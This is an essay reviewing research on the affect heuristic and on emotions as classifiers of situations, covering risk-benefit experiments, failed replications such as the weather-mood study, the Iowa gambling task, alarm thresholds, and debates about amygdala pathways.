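A chess player who judges a position by feel uses that feeling in place of further calculation. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) argue that people judge many other things this way, including nuclear power and food preservatives. In their account, experience attaches positive and negative tags to people's mental images of things. To judge something, a person consults an "affect pool" of all the tags that go with it and uses the overall feeling as a guide. This is easier than weighing pros and cons or recalling many examples. It is a case of attribute substitution, as when people valued terrorism insurance by how afraid they were.

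Slovic's group measured these tags by word association. One person associated San Diego with "good beaches", "zoo" and four other images, and rated each from −2 to 2, for a total of 10. Denver, with images such as "busy airport" and "busy streets", got 1. In one study, totals like these predicted where people went on holiday over the next 18 months. But someone who likes beaches has a reason to visit San Diego as well as a good feeling about it, and the totals don't separate the two.

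Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, distinguish two sources of feeling. Integral affect is part of how a person thinks of the thing they are judging, such as unease about nuclear power that comes from picturing radioactive waste. Incidental affect has an unrelated cause, as when a quarrel at breakfast leaves someone in a bad mood. The affect heuristic mainly concerns integral affect, but people may also judge by incidental affect if they mistake its source.

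### Why risky things seem useless

The main evidence for the heuristic concerns risk and benefit. People tend to see smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and antibiotics as the opposite. Slovic and colleagues find this surprising, because they think risk and benefit should be positively correlated in the world, if they are related at all. A very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but society is likely to ban one that is dangerous and useless. If activities were split equally among the four combinations of high or low risk and high or low benefit, banning the dangerous and useless ones would leave a correlation of +0.5 between risk and benefit.

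This argument is theoretical, not based on measurement, and it has exceptions such as cigarettes, which are still legal despite their high risk and low benefit. The technologies in a survey also aren't a fair sample of all activities. Solar power, for example, may be both useful and safe, so people who rate it that way aren't necessarily relying on their feelings.

Comparing different people's opinions of the same technology is more informative. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. But those judgements could have caused the liking or disliking. Someone may dislike pesticides because they have concluded that pesticides are dangerous and do little good.

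### Two experiments

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to show that the feeling comes first. They reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on feeling, so their judgements of risk and benefit should be more strongly opposed. Fifty-four Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, chemical plants and surfing, on seven-point scales. For 28 of the students, an on-screen clock counted down 5.2 seconds for each item, and the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

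For each item, the experimenters calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. It averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the unhurried group, and was more negative in the hurried group for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 in the hurried group and 0.07 in the unhurried group. The experimenters also calculated the correlation across items for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were extreme. That averaged −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the unhurried group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

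Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the relationship "increased greatly under time pressure", which is too strong a claim for such a small study with mixed results. The time pressure also made little difference to how long the students took. Those under pressure spent about 101 seconds on their risk ratings and the others about 127, or roughly 4.4 and 5.5 seconds per item. Neither group can have deliberated much, so the experiment hardly compares feeling with analysis.

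The other experiment is more direct. If people judge both risk and benefit from one feeling, information about only one of them should change their judgement of the other. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a paragraph about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, all three paragraphs described high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit.

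In the high-benefit paragraph on nuclear power, for example, students read that nuclear power doesn't use up fossil fuels or depend on imported oil, but they read nothing about its safety. For all three technologies, students rated the risk lower after reading about high benefits. Information about risk also affected ratings of benefit. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

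These averages reflect a tendency that many people's answers don't show. The paragraphs moved the judgement they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgement moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent.

### The replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the information experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), using the same paragraphs with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment. The table gives the average change in the judgement the paragraphs did not address, in points on a ten-point scale.

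| Paragraphs described | Judgement | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, with moderate effects. The judgement that a paragraph addressed differed by roughly 2.6 points between the high and low versions, and the other judgement differed by about 1.2 points in the opposite direction.

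The low-benefit paragraphs persuaded people that the technologies were less beneficial, but didn't make the technologies seem riskier. In the original experiment, they also failed to raise perceived risk for two of the three technologies. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not arouse much feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous. The first explanation would be consistent with the affect heuristic, but testing it would require measuring what people felt.

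Neither team measured how people's feelings about the technologies changed, so neither showed that feeling links the two judgements. Emir Efendić and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a more cognitive explanation possible. In another experiment by Efendić, with 143 people, judgements of risk depended more on recalling actual cases than on feelings, according to Newswise. Recalling cases also changed people's feelings, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

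The wording of the questions may also matter. In the online essay *Valence & Beliefs*, Steven Byrnes suggests that some people who were asked how "beneficial" food preservatives are took the question to mean whether preservatives are good on balance. Someone who understands it that way would be right to give a lower rating after learning of a danger. This could explain why ratings of benefit moved the most in the replication. It doesn't explain why news of high benefits lowered ratings of risk, unless people also took "risky" to mean "bad". In that case the low-benefit paragraphs should have raised ratings of risk, but they did not.

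Studies of experts suggest that knowledge sometimes weakens the effect. Yoav Ganzach found that financial analysts seemed to judge unfamiliar stocks by a general impression, expecting those they considered good to have high returns and low risk. For familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, in line with finance theory.

In a study by Slovic and others, British toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals from bad to good, then judged the risk of exposure to less than a hundredth of the amount that would begin to worry a regulator. At such low doses, the risks should all be close to zero. Yet for 95 of 97 toxicologists, the worse a chemical seemed, the riskier they judged the tiny dose. They may have been relying on feeling, but a toxicologist's rating of benzene as bad also reflects knowledge of the chemical. Some may have thought that even a very small dose of a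 more toxic chemical was slightly riskier.

### Whether feeling comes before thinking

The idea that feelings come first owes much to Robert Zajonc, who argued in 1980 that "preferences need no inferences". He thought people often say they decided in favour of something when they merely liked it and found the reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence was the mere-exposure effect, in which people like faces, nonsense phrases or Chinese characters more after seeing them repeatedly. A 1989 meta-analysis covered more than 200 experiments on this effect.

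Slovic and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people learned English meanings for Chinese characters, half of them pleasant, such as "beauty", and half unpleasant, such as "disease". When choosing between characters, people picked those with pleasant meanings 70 percent of the time. The experimenters then told them that the true meanings were neutral ones, such as "desk" and "linen". People learned the new meanings but kept their old preferences. This is good evidence that a feeling can outlast the belief that produced it. It isn't evidence that the feeling arose without any belief, since people's beliefs about the meanings made the characters pleasant.

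Richard Lazarus replied to Zajonc that emotion always requires an appraisal, though the appraisal can be quick and unconscious. The two disagreed partly about what counts as thinking. Lazarus has a strong case if thinking includes any processing that gives an event meaning, but if it means only deliberate inference, Zajonc is right that people can have preferences without it. They also had different cases in mind, since Zajonc was considering reactions such as a slight liking for a familiar shape, and Lazarus was considering stronger emotions such as fear and anger.

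The affect heuristic requires only that a feeling come before the particular judgement it influences, whether or not the feeling itself depends on an earlier appraisal. A student who reads about radioactive waste, becomes uneasy, and then rates nuclear power as less beneficial has used the heuristic, even if the unease came from appraising what they had read.

### Mood as information

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people also use their moods as information. When asked how satisfied they are with their lives, people may judge by how they feel at the moment, and they will be misled if the feeling comes from something other than their lives as a whole. The rival explanation was that moods affect judgment through memory, so that a sad person recalls sad events and judges their life by those.

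Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall that they designed their first experiment, published in 1983, to favour the rival explanation, that mood affects judgement by bringing matching memories to mind. They put people in a good or bad mood by having them describe a happy or sad event in detail, which would bring up such memories anyway. They also led some participants to believe that the room was affecting their mood. If memories explained the effect, blaming the room should have made no difference. But people in a bad mood reported lower satisfaction with their lives only if they could not blame the room. People in a good mood were satisfied whether or not they could attribute their mood to the room.

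In the second, much more famous experiment, a caller phoned students at the University of Illinois, either on the first sunny spring days after a long grey spell or on rainy days, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students were more satisfied on sunny days, but only if the caller had not drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people who thought about the weather realised it was causing their mood, and so disregarded the mood.

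Larger studies have found no such effect of weather. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes Australian data with 90,000 observations, in which the effect was practically zero, and an American study of a million people, which found no effect even on unusually sunny or cloudy days. The original difference was also implausibly large. At 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, it was larger than the gap between people who have recently married and people who have recently been widowed, which is about 1.5 points.

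Simonsohn concludes that the weather finding is very probably wrong, but that this doesn't refute the theory behind it. Schwarz had told him that the 1983 study was about people mistaking the source of a mood, and that the later studies didn't measure mood. His point is fair, because if weather barely affects mood, as other research suggests, then comparing sunny and rainy days is a poor way to test what moods do. But the theory has still lost its most famous piece of evidence.

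Efendic and colleagues also studied incidental mood by asking their American participants how pleasant they felt. Judgements of risk and benefit were somewhat more strongly opposed among people who felt better. Earlier research had found stronger opposition among people whom experimenters had put in a bad mood. Few of the American participants felt bad, so their answers can't settle which finding is right.

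### The Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that the tags on people's mental images are feelings based on the state of the body, which he calls somatic markers. In his theory, people learn to link these feelings to the thought of possible outcomes. A negative marker makes them wary of an outcome, and a positive one attracts them to it. He developed the theory from studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They could still remember, calculate and reason about abstract problems, but they had lost much of their ability to feel and made disastrous decisions in their own lives.

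Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested the theory with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. A player turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, but some also carry large losses, so the player loses $25 per card on average. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but the losses are smaller, so the player gains $25 per card on average.

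In 1997, Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players began to choose the good decks before they could say which decks were good. Skin sensors also detected more sweating just before these players chose from a bad deck. The patients showed no such response and kept choosing the bad decks. The researchers inferred that unconscious feelings had guided the healthy players before they knew what to do.

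Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they reported. The original experimenters had stopped the game from time to time and asked players to say all they knew about it and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such broad questions, especially things they aren't yet sure of. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students specific questions instead. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result and how often it brought losses, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stick with one.

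From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most of the students could identify one of the decks that had given them the best results so far. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring. When students chose well, they could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify the choice. Another 20 students answered the original broad questions, and their results resembled those of 1997.

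So the game doesn't show that feelings guide people before they know anything. Maia and McClelland do not claim to have shown that conscious knowledge guided the choices, since people may be able to report knowledge they weren't using. They also didn't measure sweating, so the bodily response might still have come before the knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both sweating and knowledge in 32 people. Most had enough knowledge to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before they had it, their skin responses just before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks, though a weak difference would be easy to miss in such a small study. Their responses after a loss were larger for the bad decks in that period, but only in players who showed such knowledge at some point in the game.

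It is also uncertain what the sweating means. In the original game, results from the bad decks varied more than those from the good decks. When Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks but still preferred them. The sweating may therefore reflect how much a player could win or lose on a card rather than whether the deck is bad. In *Go for broke*, Russo (2017) reports a version in which players had to try to lose, and the results did not consistently support Damasio's theory. However, Duplessis (2025) cites a 2019 meta-analysis that found a small to moderate link between skin responses before a choice and performance in the game.

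In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that the theory had never depended on players being ignorant. It holds that people need emotional signals, conscious or not, to act well on what they know. Their main evidence was the patients, some of whom worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. They asked why these patients didn't sweat before a bad choice if sweating merely results from knowing the choice is bad.

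Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer. The damage might keep a patient's knowledge from affecting either their actions or their bodily responses. Alternatively, they suggested, patients might choose badly because they have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. The bad decks look best at first, and one of them pays $100 nine times before it takes away $1,250, so this trouble alone would make a patient do badly. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good early on, the patients played about as well as healthy people.

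Bechara and colleagues respond that giving up an old choice requires a stop signal, which is itself a somatic marker. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If any signal that changes behaviour counts as a somatic marker, the patients' difficulty can't show that the signal is a feeling.

### Whether the heuristic belongs to System 1

*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) contrasts "risk as feelings", which covers fast, intuitive reactions to danger, with "risk as analysis", which uses logic and deliberation. It calls reliance on risk as feelings the affect heuristic. This definition makes the heuristic part of fast thinking, so no experiment that uses it could show that the heuristic is slow.

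Having a feeling fits Evans and Stanovich's definition of System 1, since feelings usually arise without effort or control. Relying on a feeling to make a judgment may not fit it, because people can do this deliberately. For example, someone choosing between two flats can compare the rents and the journeys to work, find little difference, and decide to take the one they like more.

Deliberation can also produce the feeling. Suppose a customer spends an hour working through a phone contract, discovers that the price doubles after a year, and gets angry with the company. If their anger about the price then leads them to expect bad customer service too, they are using the affect heuristic, even though the anger came from System 2 thinking.

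Only the experiment with the clock, of those described here, tests this directly, and it is weak. A better one would have people read the paragraphs about risk or benefit at their own pace, then make the second set of ratings while remembering a pattern of dots. The memory task should increase the effect of information about risk on judgements of benefit if people use the heuristic to save effort, and reduce it if they are working out an overall balance.

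Not all fast judgements involve feeling. Volz and Hertwig (2016) point out that Tversky and Kahneman said almost nothing about emotion in their 1974 account of biases. They didn't need to, since Tom W. can remind people of an engineering student whether or not they have feelings about engineers. Affect is one of several things people can substitute for a harder judgement, along with resemblance and ease of recall.

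### Valence as a signal

Byrnes proposes a theory of why people's feelings about a thing affect their beliefs about it. He uses the word "valence" for the goodness or badness that the brain assigns to a thought. In his theory, valence is a control signal that determines which thoughts a person keeps and which they drop. It is also a kind of sense data, like colour or smell, and so one of the features the brain uses to sort things into categories. He supports the theory mainly with everyday examples.

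Byrnes uses the control signal to explain motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want. Someone who wants to open a coconut easily keeps thinking of ways to do it, because the thought of the open coconut is pleasant. But when people try to think of ways a gadget they designed might fail, they tend to drop the thought because it is unpleasant. Worry is an exception, since anxious parents keep imagining disasters they don't want. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which holds a person's mind on the anxiety regardless of valence. That is plausible, but it means valence alone doesn't determine which thoughts people keep.

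Byrnes explains the affect heuristic mainly by the role of valence, how good or bad something feels, as sense data. He equates the heuristic with the halo effect, in which a good or bad general impression of someone or something influences judgements of its particular qualities. If people mostly like the things they call "talented", a dancer they dislike will seem less talented. He thinks this is often reasonable because good qualities tend to occur together, so a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres. He also expects any practical AI system that can direct its own thinking to have some of the same biases.

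If this is right, the feeling is part of how a person recognises what kind of thing they are dealing with, rather than something added afterwards. But valence is a single scale from bad to good, so it can't distinguish between feelings that are equally bad. The man who is shoved on a railway platform may feel just as bad whether he is angry or frightened, but he will want to confront the other person if he is angry and get away if he is frightened.

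## Feelings as classifiers of the situation

On one view of emotion, the man on the railway platform is angry or frightened because of how he has classified the event. He uses a few cues, such as the force of the shove and the look on the other person's face, to identify a type of situation, such as an insult or a danger. That classification then affects what he attends to, remembers and is ready to do, and how much evidence he needs before he believes anything further. Psychologists have no standard name for this process, but "context classifier" describes it well enough. The table gives some typical effects.

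| Situation | Feeling | Attention | Memory | Action | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Fear | Sounds, movement, exits | Hiding places, past threats | Flee, hide or freeze | Faint signs of a threat are enough |
| Contamination | Disgust | Smells, stains | What one has eaten or touched | Spit out, wash | Slight signs of dirt are enough |
| Insult | Anger | The offender's face and tone | Earlier slights | Confront or punish | Ambiguous remarks seem deliberate |
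| Safety | Calm | Whatever is interesting | Whatever the task needs | Rest, play, explore | Only a clear sign causes alarm |

The affect heuristic can't identify the type of situation, because it only scores it from bad to good. Sour milk and a rude remark may feel equally bad, but they call for different responses, such as washing off the milk or getting an apology for the remark.

### From a noise to an emotion

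Suppose someone is alone at home at night, filling in a tax return, when the stairs creak. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) explains why they would stop writing. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence, assumed that people can attend to only a few things at a time and so mostly pursue their goals one after another. A new goal can usually wait. If the person notices that they are out of milk, they can deal with it after the tax return, but they would need to respond to an intruder immediately.

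Simon concluded that any creature with urgent needs must have a noticing process, which runs more or less continuously alongside its other activities and can interrupt them. He identified emotion with this interruption. Sudden sights and sounds, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that arouse anxiety can all cause it. For example, a person might stop writing because they suddenly remember leaving the back door unlocked.

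Experience changes what interrupts people. In Simon's example, a novice cyclist trying to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to watch the road, while a skilled one can do both. Someone who has lived in the house for years may likewise stop noticing the stairs. Simon therefore associated emotion with urgent needs that arise unexpectedly in unfamiliar circumstances. He also saw that repeated interruptions could keep a person from completing a response. If the creaking continues, and each creak interrupts the person's response to the one before, they may never phone for help.

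After an interruption, a person still has to prepare for the specific situation, because a burglar and a fire require different responses. Cosmides and Tooby (2000) argue in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* that the mind consists of many specialised programs, some of which interfere with each other. For example, falling asleep is incompatible with running from a lion. They describe an emotion as a program that coordinates the others, switching some on and some off and adjusting the rest to suit one type of situation.

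The main example is a person alone at night who notices signs of a stalker. The person hears rustling that they would normally ignore. They stop feeling hungry and forget tomorrow's worries. They wonder where their baby is and who could protect them. They see a hallway cupboard as a possible hiding place, and try to remember whether an enemy looked at them furtively the last time they met. Their heart may speed up or slow down, depending on whether they need to run or keep still.

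All of this follows from classifying the situation as "possible stalking and ambush", which is narrower than "danger". Cosmides and Tooby think the word "fear" may cover several such programs, and *Evolutionary explanations of emotions* also matches different kinds of fear to different kinds of threat. Cosmides and Tooby don't require that the person feel afraid, since people often act as if they have an emotion while denying that they feel it.

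Many of these effects are predictions about what natural selection should have produced, and the evidence for them is uneven. A coordinated response to a type of situation also doesn't show that the category evolved. Simon gives the example of trained soldiers, who respond to the sound of approaching aircraft with an elaborate series of actions, though aircraft are too recent for humans to have evolved a category for them. People could learn many of their situation types in the same way.

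Cosmides and Tooby say in general terms how a person might tell a burglar from the cat. Detectors lie dormant until certain cues appear, then weigh the cues and estimate how probable a situation is. Klaus Scherer's theory of appraisal is more specific about the steps. As *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* describes it, people put an event through four checks in a fixed order:

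1. Relevance: is the creak new, is it unpleasant in itself, and does it matter to the person's goals?
2. Implications: what caused it, and what is likely to happen as a result?
3. Coping potential: could the person deal with an intruder, or adjust to the consequences?
4. Normative significance: does what is happening fit the person's standards and their view of themselves?

Different answers lead to different emotions. A burglar the person can't cope with would cause fear. A teenage son creeping in three hours late is no threat but has broken a rule, so he would cause anger. This theory needs no ready-made list of situation types, because the pattern of answers defines each type. According to *Anxiety from a Phylogenetic Perspective*, Scherer thought that simple forms of the earliest checks were inborn and might exist even in animals without a cortex, the brain's outer layer.

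There is some evidence that the checks happen in the order Scherer proposed. In *Temporal dynamics of event-related potentials related to goal conduciveness and power appraisals*, people gambled while the experimenters recorded their brains' electrical activity. After each gamble, a screen showed whether they had won, lost or broken even and, at the same moment, what they could do about it. One brain response varied with the result, and another, which normally comes later, varied with both the result and the options. Scherer's order predicts this, but people may just find a result easier to take in than a set of options. The experiment also compared only two of the checks. *Spatiotemporal pattern of appraising social and emotional relevance* still describes the order in which the brain processes different aspects of a stimulus as an open question.

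### When to raise the alarm

Whichever theory is right, something has to determine how suspicious a creak must be before the person reacts. They can make two mistakes. One is a false alarm, in which they get up and search the house for nothing, at a cost of *F*. The other is a miss, in which they ignore a real intruder, at a cost of *M*. Both costs are relative to doing the right thing. If the probability of an intruder is *p*, responding costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average and ignoring the creak costs *p* × *M*. Responding is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

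*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the person should respond whenever the chance of an intruder is above 1 percent.

Suppose there is an intruder on one night in 1,000, and a creak like this is 20 times as likely on such a night as on any other. The creak raises the odds of an intruder from 1:999 to 20:999, which is a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2 percent. The person should respond, even though about 98 percent of alarms over such creaks will be false. Over 1,019 such cases, the total loss would be 999 from always responding, compared with 20 × 99 = 1,980 from never responding.

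The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. People put up with an alarm that goes off when they burn the toast because they want one that never misses a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the idea to panic attacks, coughing and vomiting. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equal to losing 10,000, an animal should flee from any noise with at least a 1 percent chance of coming from a lion. Nesse divides the first number by the second, which is the same rule in a simpler form. An animal that flees from a real lion still uses 100 calories, so an animal that fails to flee loses only 9,900 more, and 100 / (100 + 9,900) is 1 percent.

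He concludes that 99 percent of the animal's responses will be false alarms, but that is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. A roar is much more likely than a rustle to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms should be lower. Nesse is more careful in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, where he limits a similar figure to flights "at this response threshold". So although the principle shows that many false alarms can be normal, someone who has panic attacks several times a week in ordinary shops may still have a threshold that is much too low.

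*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extends the argument to human judgement in general. According to error management theory, which Martie Haselton developed with David Buss, natural selection has biased people towards whichever mistake did less harm to their ancestors' chances of reproducing. In one example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as jumping away from a stick. A person should then jump away from an object even if its appearance is more than five times as typical of a stick as of a snake. Because sticks are also more common, the chance that the object is a snake is only about 2 percent, which is what the formula gives when one mistake does 50 times as much harm as the other.

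The bias can also go the other way. Haselton and Nettle consider a woman deciding whether a man would stay to help raise a child. If 60 percent of men would stay, and trusting a deserter is six times as harmful as rejecting a man who would have stayed, she should want evidence that is at least four times as common among men who stay as among men who leave.

Some findings fit the theory well. People judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than an equally distant sound that is getting quieter, and it is safer to be ready too early for something approaching than too late. But nobody has measured how much these mistakes harmed early humans. If researchers infer the harm from the bias they want to explain, the theory can fit almost any bias.

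It is also unclear whether the bias is in what people believe or only in what they do. Someone who jumps at a 2 percent chance of a snake may know that it is probably a stick. *The subtleties of error management* points out that if only behaviour is biased, the theory reduces to a version of expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their probability. The new claim is that people may hold inaccurate beliefs because those beliefs lead them to act safely. Inaccurate beliefs are an advantage only if something prevents people from forming accurate beliefs and acting cautiously on them.

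The difference matters for a context classifier because the verdict "danger" combines how likely a threat is with how bad it would be to miss it. That verdict is good enough for deciding whether to lock the bedroom door. But before hitting the figure on the stairs with a poker, the person needs to know how likely it is to be an intruder, because it may be the son coming home late. A 2 percent chance of an intruder is far too low to justify the blow.

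### After the alarm

Cosmides and Tooby say that a frightened person needs less evidence to respond to the next sign of a threat. The creak example shows why this can be reasonable even if the consequences of responding or not responding stay the same. The 1 percent threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Before the creak, the odds of an intruder were 1 to 999, so a sound had to be about ten times as likely with an intruder in the house as without one to justify a response. The creak raised the odds to 20 to 999, which is already above the threshold, so the person should stay on alert unless the next sound is at least about twice as likely without an intruder as with one.

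*Functional Evidence for a Dual Route to Amygdala* describes an experiment on how emotional context affects responses to sounds. Participants heard a run of predictable tones with occasional surprising ones while they judged whether neutral, happy or fearful faces were male or female. The brain's response to the predictable tones was similar whichever faces people saw, but its response to the surprising tones was strongest with fearful faces. The difference was clearest between 100 and 150 milliseconds after the tone. This suggests that signs of fear increase the response to unexpected events rather than to sounds in general, although seeing a fearful face is not the same as being afraid.

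The reasoning about odds assumes that each new sign is independent evidence. But Cosmides and Tooby also suggest that fear changes how things look, so a frightened person may see shadows as a man with a knife. If the shadow looks like a man only because the creak frightened them, it adds no evidence. A person who treats it as a second sign counts the creak twice, and a few more shadows could make them nearly certain of an intruder who isn't there.

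A different complication arises when people face the same kind of decision repeatedly. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) shows that as danger becomes more common, it can be best for animals to take fright less easily. The formula seems to imply the opposite, because any given noise is more likely to be a predator. In the paper's model, an animal uses one unit of energy at each step and gains two if it stays to feed. It dies if it feeds while a predator is present or if its energy runs out, and it can reproduce once it has stored ten units. As predators became more common, the best strategy was to flee only at stronger signs of danger.

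The reason is that an animal that flees has to feed later, when the danger will be just as great. When predators are rare, it can safely miss a meal, but when they are common, it would starve if it fled from every noise. In the formula, *F* and *M* depend on future danger, because more of it makes a lost meal matter more and surviving today worth less. There is some evidence that animals behave this way. In a study that Trimmer and colleagues cite, fish that had lived with a high level of risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues.

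The result holds only if the danger lasts. If the danger will probably pass soon, the animal should hide and eat later. Similarly, people might sensibly stay up all night after hearing that a prisoner has escaped nearby, but they can't do that every night if their street has burglaries every week. So a good classifier needs some information about how long a situation is likely to last.

### How few cues are enough

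A person who reacts within a second can't consider many cues, but research on medical decisions suggests that a classification based on few cues needn't be poor. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. In 1997 Lee Green and David Mehr published a well-known example from a Michigan hospital, where doctors were sending about 90 percent of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, many of them unnecessarily.

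The doctors tried a chart of about 50 probabilities, which they used with a pocket calculator, and their decisions improved. But the decisions remained better when the researchers took the chart away. The doctors had apparently learned which cues mattered and didn't need the calculations. Green and Mehr turned this idea into a tree:

1. Does the patient's electrocardiogram show a certain change, in what doctors call the ST segment? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
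2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, give the patient an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of a few other signs? If so, send them to coronary care, and otherwise give them an ordinary bed.

On the hospital's data, the tree detected more of the heart attacks than the doctors had, and it sent fewer of the other patients to coronary care. It also did better than the chart. The usually quoted figures come from only 89 patients, 15 of whom had heart attacks, so one patient changes the share of heart attacks detected by almost seven percentage points. One hospital's results are also weak evidence of how the tree would do elsewhere.

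A designer can make a tree more or less cautious by changing the order of its exits, without adding any cues, just as moving the alarm threshold would. Suppose the hospital changed the second question so that everyone with chest pain went straight to coronary care, and only the others went on to the third question. The new tree would catch every heart attack that the old one caught, and perhaps more, but it would also send more people to coronary care who didn't need it.

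The tree is easy for doctors to use, but finding the right questions was difficult, even though Green and Mehr could draw on the chart, which other researchers had derived from the records of many patients. If feelings classify situations well using a few cues, then evolution or a person's own experience must already have identified which cues matter. The example shows that decisions can still be good when they ignore most of the available information. It doesn't show that feelings work like trees, since doctors can follow a tree deliberately and without emotion.

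### Whether threats take a short cut

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposed how the brain can respond to a threat before identifying it. His account, which *Wired to Connect* quotes, concerns the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps produce responses to threats. Signals from the senses reach it by a "high road" through the cortex and by a shorter "low road" that bypasses the cortex. The low road is faster but provides only a crude picture. The person with the tax return might therefore tense up at the creak before recognising it as the sound of the stairs.

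LeDoux's evidence came from studies of hearing in rats. There is also good evidence from studies of sight in monkeys. In *Rapid processing of threatening faces in the amygdala of nonhuman primates*, cells in the amygdala distinguished open-mouthed, presumably threatening faces from others within 50 milliseconds. The researchers did not find this early signal in the visual cortex, and when they injected a tracer into the amygdala, they found signs of a connection that bypasses the cortex. In *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala*, cells distinguished snakes and emotional faces within 100 milliseconds. The cells' responses to snakes depended at least partly on the coarse features of the pictures, as one would expect if the early information is crude.

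But the cortex is faster than the low-road account might suggest. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* reviews studies in which cells in the visual cortex responded selectively to shapes, faces or kinds of object after 70 to 100 milliseconds. It argues that the visual cortex becomes active before the amygdala does. Many of the human studies supporting the low-road account used brain scans that are too slow to show which becomes active first. *A multi-pathway hypothesis for human visual fear signaling* describes evidence that one visual area of the cortex connects to the amygdala through several parallel pathways, which may differ in speed.

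Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argue that signals take many routes at once, including short cuts within the cortex. *The Language, Tone and Prosody of Emotions* describes one of their main pieces of evidence, a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides who can still process fearful faces normally. If so, the brain doesn't need the amygdala to give such faces special treatment. *Rapid processing of fearful faces relies on the right amygdala*, a study of people who had surgery on one temporal lobe, suggests that this treatment does depend on the amygdala. Neither result is decisive, because one patient's brain may have adapted to the damage over many years, and surgery on a temporal lobe can remove more than the amygdala.

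Pessoa and Adolphs's argument doesn't rule out a low road. *The Language, Tone and Prosody of Emotions* says the evidence favours a fast route outside the cortex, alongside other fast routes. The experiment with surprising tones also supports a direct route, because a model that included one explained early amygdala activity better than a model with only the route through the cortex. But the researchers inferred this activity from magnetic fields outside the head, which is less direct than recording from cells.

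The idea of a context classifier requires that people sort situations roughly before analysing them in detail. They could do that through the cortex, so the idea doesn't depend on who is right about the anatomy. A tenth of a second is much too short for deliberation by either route.

### Whether the verdict comes before the feeling

In psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, people make sense of bodily sensations using the context and the emotion concepts they have learned. They can experience a pounding heart as fear on a dark staircase and as excitement before a race. Barrett rejects the idea that each emotion has its own detector or program. She recalls feeling flushed and fluttery on a date as a student and deciding that she must be attracted to the man, when she was in fact coming down with flu.

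If Barrett is right, people classify the situation first, and that classification produces the feeling of fear. According to *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*, Scherer also holds that people appraise an event before they become aware of a feeling, and that they may or may not name the emotion afterward. The two theories differ more about what the classification requires than about the order. In Barrett's theory, it requires a concept of fear, so a baby without the concept could be upset and agitated but not afraid. In Scherer's theory, an event can cause an emotion in someone who has no name or category for it.

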